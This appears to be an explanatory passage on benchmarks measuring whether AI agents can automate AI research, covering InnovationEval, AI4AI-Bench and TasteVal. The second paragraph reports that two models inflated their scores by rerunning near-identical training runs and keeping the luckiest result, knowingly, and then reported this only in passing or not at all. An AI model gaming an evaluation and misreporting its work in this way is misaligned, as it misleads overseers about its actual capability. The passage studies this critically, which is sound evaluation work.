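Nobody knows how much there was for any of these searches to find. InnovationEval, a test by the research institute Epoch AI, avoids this uncertainty by giving agents a problem that humans have already solved well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) explains that the human solution was a 2026 method for post-training, the further training that a language model gets after it has learned from raw text. In this method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the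 paper describing the method. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong baseline to beat.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35 percent of the human method's gain, or 15 percent after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest result, although their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) makes it harder to benefit from lucky runs by having agents submit code, which the benchmark then runs from scratch.

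InnovationEval is the clearest evidence that gains can remain after an agent search fails to find them. A human team had published a worthwhile gain, and two of the best models available missed most of it. This was only one task, though. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short of its score, so some of the difficulty was in carrying out the idea as well as thinking of it.

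The results also go out of date quickly. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that leading models struggled to reproduce known speedrun records even with detailed hints. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, with a fixed second agent writing the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less experimental computation than the best human expert to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). That multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

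Christiano told Yudkowsky to expect a stage like this, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. Opus 5.5 may already be better than mediocre at choosing experiments. But Sherburn's other measure, the final score that models reach, has not sped up in this way and still doubles about every 14.6 months. If that difference lasts, agents will use up the gains near existing recipes faster and more cheaply, but their ability to move further from those recipes will grow more slowly.
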